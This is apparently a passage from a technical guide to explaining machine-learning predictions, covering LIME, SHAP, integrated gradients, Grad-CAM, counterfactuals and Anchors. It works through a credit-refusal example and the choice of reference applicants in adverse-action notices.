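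Sorting values into ranges causes this. The coefficient compares weighted averages inside and outside a range, and at certain neighbourhood widths the two averages are equal. Garreau and von Luxburg also explain that if the neighbourhood is too wide, the surrogate has to imitate the whole model. If it is too narrow, almost every variant that counts looks the same as the original, leaving nothing to fit. They knew of no well-founded rule for choosing a width in between.

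The choice of width and number of variants differs accordingly. The default width is 0.25 for images and 1.5 for a table with four features. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) used a width of 0.1 and 200 variants for each prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues used 15,000 variants in some of their experiments. Widths are hard to compare across studies because their effect depends on how each study measures distance.

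With more parts, there are soon too many combinations to try them all, and width and sample size begin to interact. An image with 20 patches has about a million variants. Tan and colleagues calculated that if LIME switches each patch on or off with equal chance, only about 2 variants in 100,000 have at most one patch off. At the default width, a variant with one patch off gets a weight of about one ten-millionth, and a variant with half the patches off gets about 10⁻⁷⁰. A typical sample therefore contains almost no variants with meaningful weight. LIME's default settings also include a small penalty on large coefficients, which pulls them all towards zero when the weights are this small. On 100 photographs, repeated runs with more than 2,000 variants each still differed on many of the 20 most important patches.

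Their remedy is to generate mostly close variants instead of generating distant ones and then ignoring them. In one version, each patch stays on with probability 1/(1 + r). With enough variants, this gives the same explanation as LIME, and Tan and colleagues report stable results from 200 to 400 variants. At the default width, however, that probability is about 0.9999999, so by their formula 400 variants of a 20-patch image would almost certainly all be copies of the original. Agreement between such runs means very little. The approach is sound, but it needs a wider neighbourhood so that some variants differ from the original.

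Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them alongside the result. For LIME, that means reporting at least the parts, the "off" values, how the variants are drawn and the width. A developer could use such a list to reproduce the explanation, but it would be little help to a refused applicant, who cannot tell what a different width would have shown. Whoever prepares the explanation should try several widths and should not present one fact as the main reason if the order of the facts changes with the width.

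### The husky and wolf experiment

Much of LIME's reputation comes from an experiment in the 2016 paper, in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They trained it on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

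The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labeled one husky in snow a wolf and one wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the responses and decided by majority whether each student had identified the background as a feature.

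| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no comparison group took a second look without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow anyway. The flaw was also very easy to see because the snow occupied its own part of the picture. Even so, LIME showed only which part of the image influenced the classifier, not which property of that part mattered. A highlighted patch of snow could mean that the classifier relied on the snow itself or only on its brightness. The experiment supports using LIME to help trained people find a suspicious feature, but it provides little evidence about whether LIME can rank four legitimate reasons for refusing a loan.

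### Building other surrogates, and using trees

Sokol and colleagues argue that LIME, which people often treat as the only surrogate method, is one combination of three interchangeable modules: the translation into understandable parts, the sampling of variants, and the simple model that produces the explanation. They call the framework bLIMEy, short for "build LIME yourself". Separating the modules lets people replace one that suits their problem badly, but changing one can undermine another. Sokol and colleagues criticise an earlier paper that tried to improve LIME's sampling for this reason. The paper compared its method with a version of LIME that had the sorting into ranges turned off, and LIME depends on those ranges to stay local.

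The third module determines the kind of explanation people get. A linear surrogate gives feature importance, and its coefficients are comparable only if the features are on the same scale and reasonably independent. A decision tree gives conditions. For the loan decision, a tree can check history, then utilisation, then delinquency, then inquiries, and approve as soon as either of the first two is absent. It needs only five endpoints to get all 16 combinations right, and it shows that history and utilisation count only together. In *FAT Forensics* (2019), a toolbox that includes bLIMEy, a tree also followed a curved boundary between two groups of points more closely than a linear surrogate did.

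Sokol and Flach developed this idea into LIMEtree, which fits one tree to the probabilities of several classes at once. LIME fits a separate surrogate for each class, so its explanations may contradict one another. *LIMETREE* (2025) compares the two methods on image and table data, using the three classes with the highest predicted probabilities. The basic version of LIMEtree imitated the models more accurately than LIME did, at about two thirds of LIME's complexity. The study measured complexity as the depth of the tree or the number of coefficients, each as a share of its maximum, so the figure does not measure how much effort people need to read an explanation.

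A tree with one endpoint for every combination of image patches matches an image model perfectly on those combinations. But such a tree amounts to a lookup table of the model's answers, with 1,024 endpoints for just ten patches, and the answers still depend on the colour that covers the missing patches. On tabular data, even the full tree was imperfect, because many different numbers fall into the same range and must share an endpoint.

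A small trial also compared LIMEtree with LIME. Eight people, six of whom had a background in machine learning, saw explanations for a picture containing, for instance, a cat, a dog and a ball, and had to say how the presence of one object affected the model's confidence in another. They answered 25% more questions correctly with LIMEtree, although all of them rated it difficult or very difficult to use and LIME easy or very easy. Eight people are too few to settle much, but the questions were about how parts of a picture interact, which LIME's linear explanations cannot show.

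Other recent work also replaces the straight line. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* draws variants from a small ball around the input and fits a surrogate made of line segments, which can bend. On diabetes and wine data, its errors were smaller and less variable than LIME's. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a tree-like neural network as the surrogate. A more flexible surrogate usually fits better, but at some point it becomes as hard to read as the model it was meant to explain.

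### When a surrogate is the right choice

A surrogate suits a developer who wants to look through many predictions for features the model should not be using. The developer can notice that "Posting" is on the list even if the features are ranked in the wrong order. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models that used at most ten features for any prediction, it found more than 90% of those features on average. LIME can also be fast. Using 5,000 variants of the input, it explained a prediction from a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, though explaining one from a large image network took about ten minutes.

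Mathematical analysis supports LIME most strongly when the model is close to linear. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) shows that, given enough variants, LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the true ones, and features that the model ignores get zero. However, each feature has its own multiplier, and the width can push that multiplier to zero, as happened with the vanishing feature. For models that divide the inputs into boxes and give each box a fixed value, as decision trees do, the same paper found misleading artefacts. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) is more favourable to the text version, which gave meaningful explanations of simple decision trees as well as linear models. The text version has no ranges to choose, because words are either present or absent.

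When an input has only a dozen or so parts, querying the model on every combination and fitting a tree is better than sampling combinations and fitting a line. When the model's formula is readable, as in the loan example, a surrogate only adds error. One particular weighting makes LIME's regression compute Shapley values, which divide the score among the parts by fixed rules, so there is no kernel width to choose.

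A letter to a refused applicant needs more care than a developer's search. LIME's coefficients estimate how the model's output would change if an input changed, and anyone who can run LIME can also check those estimates by querying the model. For the applicant in the example, this takes one more query, with low utilisation and all other inputs unchanged.

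## Dividing a score among the inputs

Shapley values divide the whole score among the features by a fixed rule, which avoids the choice of width that LIME requires. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 as a way for players to share their winnings when some of them achieve more together than apart. If the features are the players and the model's score is the winnings, each feature's share is its attribution.

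### Averaging over every order of arrival

The calculation starts from the reference applicant, who has none of the four facts and scores 0, and adds the refused applicant's facts one at a time. Each fact's credit is the number of points the score rises when that fact is added. Delinquency always adds 3 points and inquiries always add 2.5. A short history adds 4 points if high utilisation has already been added and nothing otherwise, so its credit depends on the order.

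Shapley's solution is to average over all 24 possible orders of the four facts. Utilisation comes before history in half of them, so history gets half of 4 points, or 2. Utilisation gets 2 for the same reason. The full division is 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which adds up to 9.5.

In symbols, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The payoff v(S) is the score when only the features in S have the applicant's values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With four features, it is 1/4 for groups of none or three and 1/12 for groups of one or two. History adds something only to groups that contain utilisation. There are three such groups with a weight of 1/12 and one with a weight of 1/4, which makes 1/2 in total, and half of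 4 points is again 2.

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the total meets four conditions:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Null player: a feature that never adds anything gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two parts, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the parts.

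History and utilisation get 2 points each because of symmetry. The proof is the main argument for using Shapley values, but it covers only how to divide v. Whoever computes the explanation still has to choose v, and most disputes about Shapley values concern that choice.

### Dividing the decision instead

Suppose the payoff is 1 when the lender refuses and 0 when it approves. In each of the 24 orders, exactly one fact turns approval into refusal, and that fact gets all the credit for that order.

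| Fact that tips the decision | When it does so | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | Arrives last (6 orders), or third, after utilisation and one of the other two (4) | 10 | 5/12 |
| High utilisation | Arrives last (6 orders), or third, after history and one of the other two (4) | 10 | 5/12 |
| Delinquency | Arrives third, after history and utilisation | 2 | 1/12 |
| Inquiries | Arrives third, after history and utilisation | 2 | 1/12 |

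The facts rank in the opposite order when the lender divides the decision instead of the score. A notice with two reasons would then list the short history and high utilisation instead of the delinquency and inquiries. Removing either the short history or the high utilisation would get the loan approved, but removing only the delinquency or only the inquiries would not.

Dividing the decision has drawbacks too. It hides the half-point difference between delinquency and inquiries, and its shares depend on the cutoff. If the lender moved the cutoff from 6 to 6.75, adding inquiries could no longer turn an approval into a refusal, and the shares would become 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0. The division of the score would stay the same, which makes it more useful to a developer.

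### How SHAP computes the values

The best-known software for this is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all produce explanations of the same form, a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They proved that, among explanations of this form, only Shapley values meet three requirements. Local accuracy means that the constant and the numbers add up to the model's output. Missingness means that an absent feature gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every situation, that feature's number must not fall. LIME's usual settings violate local accuracy, consistency or both. In the loan example, LIME's widest neighbourhood gave a fitted score of 8.5 instead of 9.5.

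SHAP usually starts from the average output over many people rather than the output for a single reference applicant. If half of the applicants at the lender with many young customers have both a short history and high utilisation, and the rest have neither, the average score is 2.55. SHAP then divides the remaining 6.95 points, giving 1 each to history and utilisation, 2.7 to delinquency and 2.25 to inquiries.

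Exact calculation requires the payoff for every group of features. That is 16 groups for the loan, but more than a million for 20 features. Kernel SHAP avoids this by reusing LIME's regression with a different weight for each variant:

weight = (M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

Here s is the number of features that are on, and C(M, s) is the number of ways to choose s features out of M. For the loan, variants with one or three facts on get a weight of 1/4, and variants with two get 1/8. The weight is infinite when no facts or all facts are on, which forces the surrogate to match the model's scores for the reference and the applicant exactly. Fitting the surrogate to all 16 combinations gives coefficients of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, with a constant of 0. LIME gives more weight to variants close to the applicant, whereas Kernel SHAP gives a variant with one fact on the same weight as a variant with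 one fact off. For models with many features, Kernel SHAP samples the variants. Lundberg and Lee found that Kernel SHAP needs fewer queries than sampling orders of arrival to reach similar accuracy.

Lundberg, Erion and Lee followed in 2018 with Tree SHAP, which works on decision trees and on models that add up many trees. At each split, the algorithm follows the applicant's branch if the feature is in the group. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Repeating this for every group would take too long, so the algorithm goes down the tree once and tracks how much weight groups of each size send to each endpoint. An endpoint depends only on the few features on the path to it, so the work grows with the size and depth of the tree instead of doubling with every extra feature. Because of additivity, the algorithm can explain each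 tree separately and add up the results.

### Filling in the missing features

Computing v(S) requires values for the features outside S. Marginal replacement draws these values from all applicants, while conditional replacement draws them only from applicants who match on the features in S. The two methods can give different results when features are correlated.

Suppose the loan file also records whether a debt collector has written to the applicant, and collectors write to every applicant with a delinquency and to no one else. The formula does not use this record. One applicant in ten has both a delinquency and a letter, so delinquency adds 0.3 points to the average score.

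| | Delinquency | Collector's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal replacement | 2.7 | 0 |
| Conditional replacement | 1.35 | 1.35 |

With marginal replacement, learning about the letter doesn't change the expected points, while learning about the delinquency raises them from 0.3 to 3, whether it is learned first or second. With conditional replacement, each fact implies the other, so whichever is learned first raises the expected points from 0.3 to 3 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each fact half of the 2.7-point increase.

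Marginal replacement shows which inputs the formula uses, while conditional replacement shows how informative each fact is about the score. Only the marginal version is safe for a notice under Regulation B, because the lender may name only factors that it scored. But marginal replacement, like LIME, runs the model on combinations of facts that cannot occur, such as a collector's letter without a delinquency. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with conditional replacement, then suggest assuming that features are independent to simplify the calculation. Two people who both report "SHAP values" may therefore have computed different quantities.

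The versions sometimes agree. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes a model that adds two features whose values are always equal, and both kinds of replacement give each feature the same number. Correlation causes a further problem when people compare models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally good models may rely on different features.

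Averaging also requires a choice of scale. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives the example of two equally likely cases with log-odds of 0 and 4, which average 2. Averaging the two probabilities, 50% and 98%, and converting the result back to log-odds gives 1.05. An explanation of the probability can therefore differ from an explanation of the score even when everything else is the same.

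### The Wells Fargo procedure and the choice of reference

The procedure from Wells Fargo that would name delinquency and inquiries in the example uses Shapley values with a single reference. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed it for Regulation B notices. It has four steps:

1. Combine strongly correlated features, such as several measures of late payment, into one factor.
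2. Choose an approved reference profile.
3. Switch the factors from the reference's values to the applicant's in every possible order, and average what each switch adds to the log-odds of default.
4. Name the factors with the largest averages as the reasons.

With a single reference there is no population to average over. Nair and colleagues consider the calculation practical for up to about 20 factors.

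They tested the procedure on simulated data for 50,000 credit card customers. The model was a neural network, which they constrained so that, for example, more late payments could never lower the predicted risk. One refused applicant had a predicted default probability of 85.8%. With the features kept separate, the largest contributions were 1.85 for the number of late accounts, 1.71 for the amount past due and 1.57 for the age of the applicant's credit. A notice with two reasons would have listed late payment twice. After grouping, late payments contributed 4.48 and credit age 1.79, so the notice would list both. The separate contributions of the three late-payment features add up to 4.55, not 4.48, so a lender has to recompute the values for groups instead of adding up the old ones.

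The reference in this test took the 75th percentile of each feature and had a default probability of only 1.6%, although the lender would approve anyone up to 25%. Another applicant, with a probability of 29.4%, was refused. In log-odds, this applicant was 3.24 above the reference but only 0.22 above the cutoff, so 93% of the difference that the procedure divided was within the approved range. The procedure works with any reference. Nair and colleagues also discuss using the closest point on the approval line, or the closest point that the applicant can reach by changing only some features. They warn that the line is itself an estimate, and that it may be hard to explain to customers why each had a different reference.

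Shanklin and colleagues want a reference near the approval line and note that the procedure allows this. In the loan example, the applicants who are barely approved all have the delinquency and the inquiries, but they fall into three groups.

| Reference | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the four facts | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Just approved: long history, low utilisation | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
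| Just approved: short history, low utilisation | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Just approved: long history, high utilisation | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the reference to the approval threshold corrects the notice without changing Shapley's rule. But the explanation still attributes the result to history, utilisation or both, depending on which of the three just-approved references is used. For an applicant who can pay down a card but can't quickly lengthen their credit history, the most useful reference is the one with the same short history.

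Sudjianto, who also worked on the Wells Fargo procedure, and Burakov measured how often this choice matters in simulated credit records. They compared each refused applicant with 50 applicants who had only just passed. They first drew the 50 at random, then chose the 50 whom the model treated most like the refused applicant. This switch changed the main reason for 32% of refused applicants, while replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%. In one case, which they picked because the change was extreme, the applicant had a recent serious delinquency and used 53% of their credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, so delinquency contributed 1.87 and card borrowing −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency but used only 27% on average, so borrowing became the main reason, contributing 1.14. Putting the reference near the approval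 line is a good rule, but a lender that follows it still has a lot of freedom in choosing the comparison group.

The appropriate reference point depends on the question. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares each candidate with a member of the advantaged group, because comparing them with the average candidate would confuse group membership with unfair treatment. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely offer a neutral reference point, so attributions can change depending on whether missing features are set to zero, the mean or the median.

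Even with a fixed reference, someone has to decide how to treat joint effects. Shapley's rule splits the 4 joint points between the two facts, although removing either fact would take off all 4. Ranking facts by how many points would be lost without them reflects this, but it fails when either fact is enough on its own. Shanklin and colleagues imagine a penalty that applies if either of two facts is present. When both are present, removing one changes nothing, so the ranking would give neither fact any credit for the penalty.

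### Gradients for images and text

A photograph may have hundreds of thousands of pixels, so methods that switch inputs on and off become slow. Gradient methods are faster but need access to the inside of the model. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each input, and each slope measures how fast the score would change if that input changed slightly. A neural network can compute all of them in one backward pass. In 2013 Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman used these slopes to draw saliency maps, in which the brightest pixels have the steepest slopes.

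Taking the gradient of the loan score requires treating the four facts as numbers that can vary between 0 and 1. The slope of 4hu + 3d + 2.5i is 4u for history and 4h for utilisation, so the gradient at the applicant's values is 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. The total is 13.5 because the 4 joint points count twice. LIME approaches these same numbers as its neighbourhood narrows, so the plain gradient also ranks the facts more usefully for the applicant than the Shapley values of the score do. This works only because the formula is a straight line in each fact when the others stay fixed. A neural network's output often flattens out instead. Once a picture contains plenty of evidence for "dog", slightly more evidence barely changes the output, so the slope can be close to zero even at the pixels that mattered most.

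Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, address this by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a reference r to the input x:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − rⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (r + α(x − r)) dα

At a fraction α of the way from the empty file to the applicant's file, the slope for history is 4α, which averages 2 as α goes from 0 to 1. The resulting values are 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, which add up to 9.5 and match the Shapley values.

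The match is partly luck, because gradient methods depend on how the formula behaves at values no applicant can have, such as half a delinquency. For example, h² equals h when h is 0 or 1, so a programmer could replace 4hu with 4h²u without changing anyone's score, but a gradient method could then divide that score differently.

| Method | History | Utilisation | Delinquency | Inquiries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
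| Gradient, with 4hu | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Gradient, with 4h²u | 8 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients, with 4hu | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Integrated gradients, with 4h²u | 2.67 | 1.33 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Shapley values, with either | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

Gradient methods suit inputs that vary smoothly, such as the brightness of a pixel, but the attributions still depend on the reference. Many people use an all-black image, which gives zero attribution to pixels that are already black, the same problem as with LIME's black coverings. For text, the network first turns each word into a list of numbers, and software usually adds up the attributions for each word's numbers. The reference is often a list of zeros, and most points on the line between it and a real word don't correspond to any word.

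Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2016, gives a coarser picture. It applies mainly to convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns and record in a set of small grids where they found each one. Grad-CAM takes the last set of these grids and works in four steps:

1. Compute the slope of the class score, such as the score for "dog", with respect to every cell of every grid.
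2. Average the slopes within each grid to get one weight for that grid.
3. Multiply each grid by its weight and add the grids together.
4. Set negative totals to zero and enlarge the result to the size of the image.

If two grids have weights of 2 and −1, a cell with the values 3 and 1 gets 5, while a cell with the values 0 and 4 gets −4 and is left blank. The heat map therefore shows regions that supported the class but omits evidence against it, and its numbers do not add up to the score. It is often easier to read than scattered bright pixels, but checking whether a map depends on what the network learned requires a separate test, such as randomising the network's weights.

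None of these methods can explain the decision directly. A yes/no decision is flat everywhere except at the cutoff, so its slope is zero.

### The impossibility theorem

The most general objection to Shapley values and integrated gradients is that they don't show how a small change to an input would affect the output. Suppose that a model computes risk from income alone. An applicant earns 24,000, the reference earns 50,000, and the applicant's risk is 5 points higher. Any method whose attributions add up to the difference in risk must assign 5 points to income, whether risk falls steadily as income rises or increases until income reaches 28,000 and then drops sharply. But a raise of 2,000 would lower the applicant's risk in the first case and increase it in the second.

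Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned this idea into a theorem. It covers methods that are complete, meaning that the numbers add up to the difference from the reference, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature's number depends only on its own part of the model. SHAP and integrated gradients are both. Suppose someone uses such an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about the model near an input, such as "a higher income raises the risk" and "a higher income lowers it". Sensitivity and specificity are the chances of being right when one or the other is true, for the least favourable model. The theorem is

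specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

and a coin flip does equally well. The theorem requires that the model can bend freely, as ordinary neural networks can, and that the reference lies at least partly outside the range of changes in question.

Real models may rarely be the least favourable ones, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. In one family of simple curves, the sign of the attribution was wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained neural networks on five tables of data, including one of credit approvals, and three sets of images. They tested how well each method predicted whether raising a feature by up to a tenth of its range would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much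 better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

Another reply is to constrain the model, as Nair and colleagues did. If a higher income can never raise the predicted risk, the troublesome case cannot occur. But then everyone knows the direction of the effect in advance and doesn't need an attribution to find it.

A better reply is to move the reference. The theorem does not cover a reference inside the range of changes the reader is asking about, and the experiments did not test one. If the reference is the applicant's own file with one feature changed, the attribution for that feature is exactly the effect of the change. But the attribution is then just a query to the model, which Bilodeau and colleagues already recommend. They calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to check whether a model responds to any of ten features, with no false alarms and a better than 90%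 chance of detecting a real response, as long as the model's output cannot change too abruptly.

### Large values for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, raise a different objection, that Shapley values can give an irrelevant feature a score larger in magnitude than those of relevant ones. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, meaning a set of feature values that guarantees the output but would not if any were removed. Their example is a small decision tree with four yes/no features. It outputs 1 when feature 1 is absent and exactly one of the other three is present, and 0 otherwise. When no features are present, the absence of features 2, 3 and 4 is enough to guarantee an output of 0, so feature 1 is irrelevant. Yet its Shapley value is 0.17, while the other three get −0.12 each.

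This happens because SHAP averages over inputs very different from the one it is explaining. The average output is 3/16 over all 16 inputs. It doubles to 3/8 over the 8 inputs where feature 1 is absent, even though feature 1 makes no difference when the other features are absent.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked every function of four yes/no features whose output is not always the same. In 62% of these functions, an irrelevant feature got a larger value than a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature got the largest value for at least one input. A function counts toward these percentages even if the problem occurs for only one of its 16 inputs. Counted by input, their figures come to about 10% and 0.16%. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) shows how to build larger models with the same faults.

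They concluded that Shapley values are "fundamentally flawed" for explanation, but two of the same researchers took a milder view a year later. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) attributes the problem to the payoff, not Shapley's rule, and proposes new payoffs. A simple one gives a group of features 1 if the group guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the example with four features, feature 1 then gets zero and the others get 1/3 each. For the loan refusal, this payoff produces 5/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 1/12, the same shares as dividing the decision. Political scientists have long used the same calculation, the Shapley–Shubik index, to measure voters' power.

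The repair resolves the objection for someone who wants to know what guaranteed the decision. A developer who wants to know where the points in a score came from can still use the original payoff, as long as nobody presents the result as a ranking of which inputs were decisive.

### What a reader may conclude

An attribution supports a narrow claim, such as "Compared with an applicant who has none of the four facts, delinquency accounts for 3 of the 9.5 points, with joint effects shared equally." The number 3 has no clear meaning without the reference applicant.

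A developer can conclude from a non-zero Shapley value that the model uses the feature, provided the calculation is exact and uses a fixed reference or marginal replacement. This is enough to catch a model that relies on a feature it shouldn't.

A score of zero does not prove that an input has no effect. In the loan example, delinquency gets zero against every just-approved reference applicant because those applicants also have a delinquency. A score can also be zero because opposite effects cancel out. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain entry criteria had no effect on the trial's estimate of how well a treatment worked, but the values alone could not establish this.

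A large contribution to the score also doesn't show that a feature helps much in predicting whether someone will repay. Sudjianto and Burakov compared each feature group's contribution with the information it adds about default once the rest of the file is known. Among refused applicants, card borrowing contributed 0.42 to the score difference on average, but the information it added was only 0.19, because late payments and inquiries already revealed much of the same financial stress. Grouping also hides detail, since a large number for card borrowing could result from a high balance, a low limit or high utilisation. The lender has to find out which before it writes the letter.

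The sign can also mislead. The applicant in Sudjianto and Burakov's extreme case had a credit history of more than 24 years, and its length added 0.40 to their risk when compared with the random group. The researchers had built the simulation so that, among people with high utilisation, those with shorter credit histories were safer. A letter based on the 0.40 would tell the applicant that their credit history was too long.

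## Finding which changes would reverse a decision

A refused applicant who wants to know what would have got the loan approved needs a counterfactual explanation rather than a breakdown of the score. The lender can find one by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the model until the result is an approval.

### Searching for the closest change

Trying every change works for four yes/no facts but not for dozens of numerical features. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a search that resembles training in reverse. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights until the outputs fit. Their search holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input until the output reaches a target. It looks for the altered input x′ that minimises

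λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x is the original input, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered one, y′ is the target score and d is a distance. λ sets how much it matters to hit the target, and the search raises λ until the score is close enough. Because the search can get stuck, Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

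Their distance adds up the changes in all the features:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the typical gap between a person's value and the median. Dividing by it makes a given change count for less in a feature that varies widely between people. Adding up absolute changes rather than their squares favours explanations that alter only a few features, which are easier to read. Suppose a score must fall by 10 points, and each unit of change in one feature lowers it by 2 points, while each unit in another lowers it by 1. Changing the first feature by 5 units and leaving the second alone gives the smallest total of absolute changes. Changing the first by 4 units and the second by 2 gives the smallest total of squares, 16 + 4 = 20, compared with 25 for changing only the first.

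The choice of distance affects the answers in practice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, one student would have needed an earlier grade average of −1.6 and another one of 8.4. With the distance above, the grade averages did not change and the answers became readable, such as "If your LSAT was 34.0, you would have an average predicted score".

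For both Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which shows that their predictions depended on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged would not show that a prediction is independent of race, because it reveals only some of what a decision depends on.

### Minimal changes and sufficient reasons

A change is minimal if no part of it would be enough alone. The refused loan applicant has three minimal changes:

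- a longer credit history, which lowers the score to 5.5;
- lower card utilisation, which also lowers it to 5.5;
- no delinquency and few inquiries together, which lower it to 4.

A search for the fewest altered facts would return one of the first two and never the third. But the third might be the one that mattered if a fraudster had opened accounts in the applicant's name, since both entries could then be false.

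Two sets of facts guarantee the refusal by themselves. Each of these sufficient reasons shares a fact with every minimal change.

| Sufficient reason | Shared with "longer history" | Shared with "lower utilisation" | Shared with "no delinquency and few inquiries" |
|---|---|---|---|
| History, utilisation and delinquency | History | Utilisation | Delinquency |
| History, utilisation and inquiries | History | Utilisation | Inquiries |

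In any model, a sufficient reason for a refusal must share at least one fact with every change that would reverse the refusal. If they had no fact in common, someone could make the change and leave every fact in the sufficient reason untouched. The sufficient reason would then guarantee a refusal and the change would produce an approval, which is a contradiction.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, proved the stronger result that the sufficient reasons are exactly the smallest sets that contain at least one fact from every minimal change, and that the same holds with the two swapped. Any set that contains a fact from each of the three changes above must include history and utilisation, plus either delinquency or inquiries, which gives the two sufficient reasons. A program that can list all the explanations of one kind can therefore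 use them to work out the other kind. The paper calls sufficient reasons "abductive explanations" and minimal changes "contrastive explanations".

The lists can be far too long to show anyone. If a lender refused everyone with at least 10 of 20 equally serious facts against them, an applicant with all 20 would have 184,756 sufficient reasons and 167,960 minimal changes. Decision trees are easier to handle. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can efficiently compute all of a tree's minimal changes, though not all of its sufficient reasons.

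Other models can be approximated with a surrogate tree. In *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018) fitted a tree near the input and compared the input's branch with the nearest branch that had the other outcome. On three small datasets, their explanations averaged 1.33 conditions. The trees' agreement with the models was 0.93, where 1 is perfect, so anyone using this method should still run the suggested change through the real model.

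### Anchors

Checking a counterfactual explanation takes one query. A sufficient reason is harder to check because it must hold for every combination of the remaining features, and 30 yes/no features have more than a billion combinations. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), by the researchers behind LIME, first described an approximation called Anchors.

An anchor is a rule such as "short history and high utilisation". Its precision is the share of inputs satisfying the rule for which the model gives the same output as for the original. The Anchors method estimates precision by sampling. It builds the rule one condition at a time, adding whichever condition gives the highest precision, until the estimate passes a threshold such as 95%. The current version, described in *MAnchors* (2025), looks at the rules that very probably pass the threshold and selects the one with the greatest coverage, meaning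 the one that applies to the most inputs.

Precision depends on where the samples come from. Suppose half of a lender's applicants have a delinquency and half have many inquiries, independently of each other. The rule "short history and high utilisation" has a precision of 75%, and Anchors would add a third fact. If both shares were 80%, only 4% of applicants would have neither, so the same rule would reach 96% precision and Anchors could stop there, even though an applicant with only a short history and high utilisation would still get the loan.

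*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) tested Anchors on images of handwritten digits with a precision threshold of 95%. The measured precision was much lower, about 66% in one comparison. Part of the gap may come from the sampling, because the test drew its samples from a learned model of what digits look like, while Anchors fills in missing pixels differently. A loan officer can use an anchor to see what usually settles such cases, but should not present it as a guarantee in a letter.

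### Choosing which changes to show

When many changes would work, showing several lets the reader pick one that suits them. DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) introduced in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, searches for a whole set at once. It minimises

average miss of the target + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

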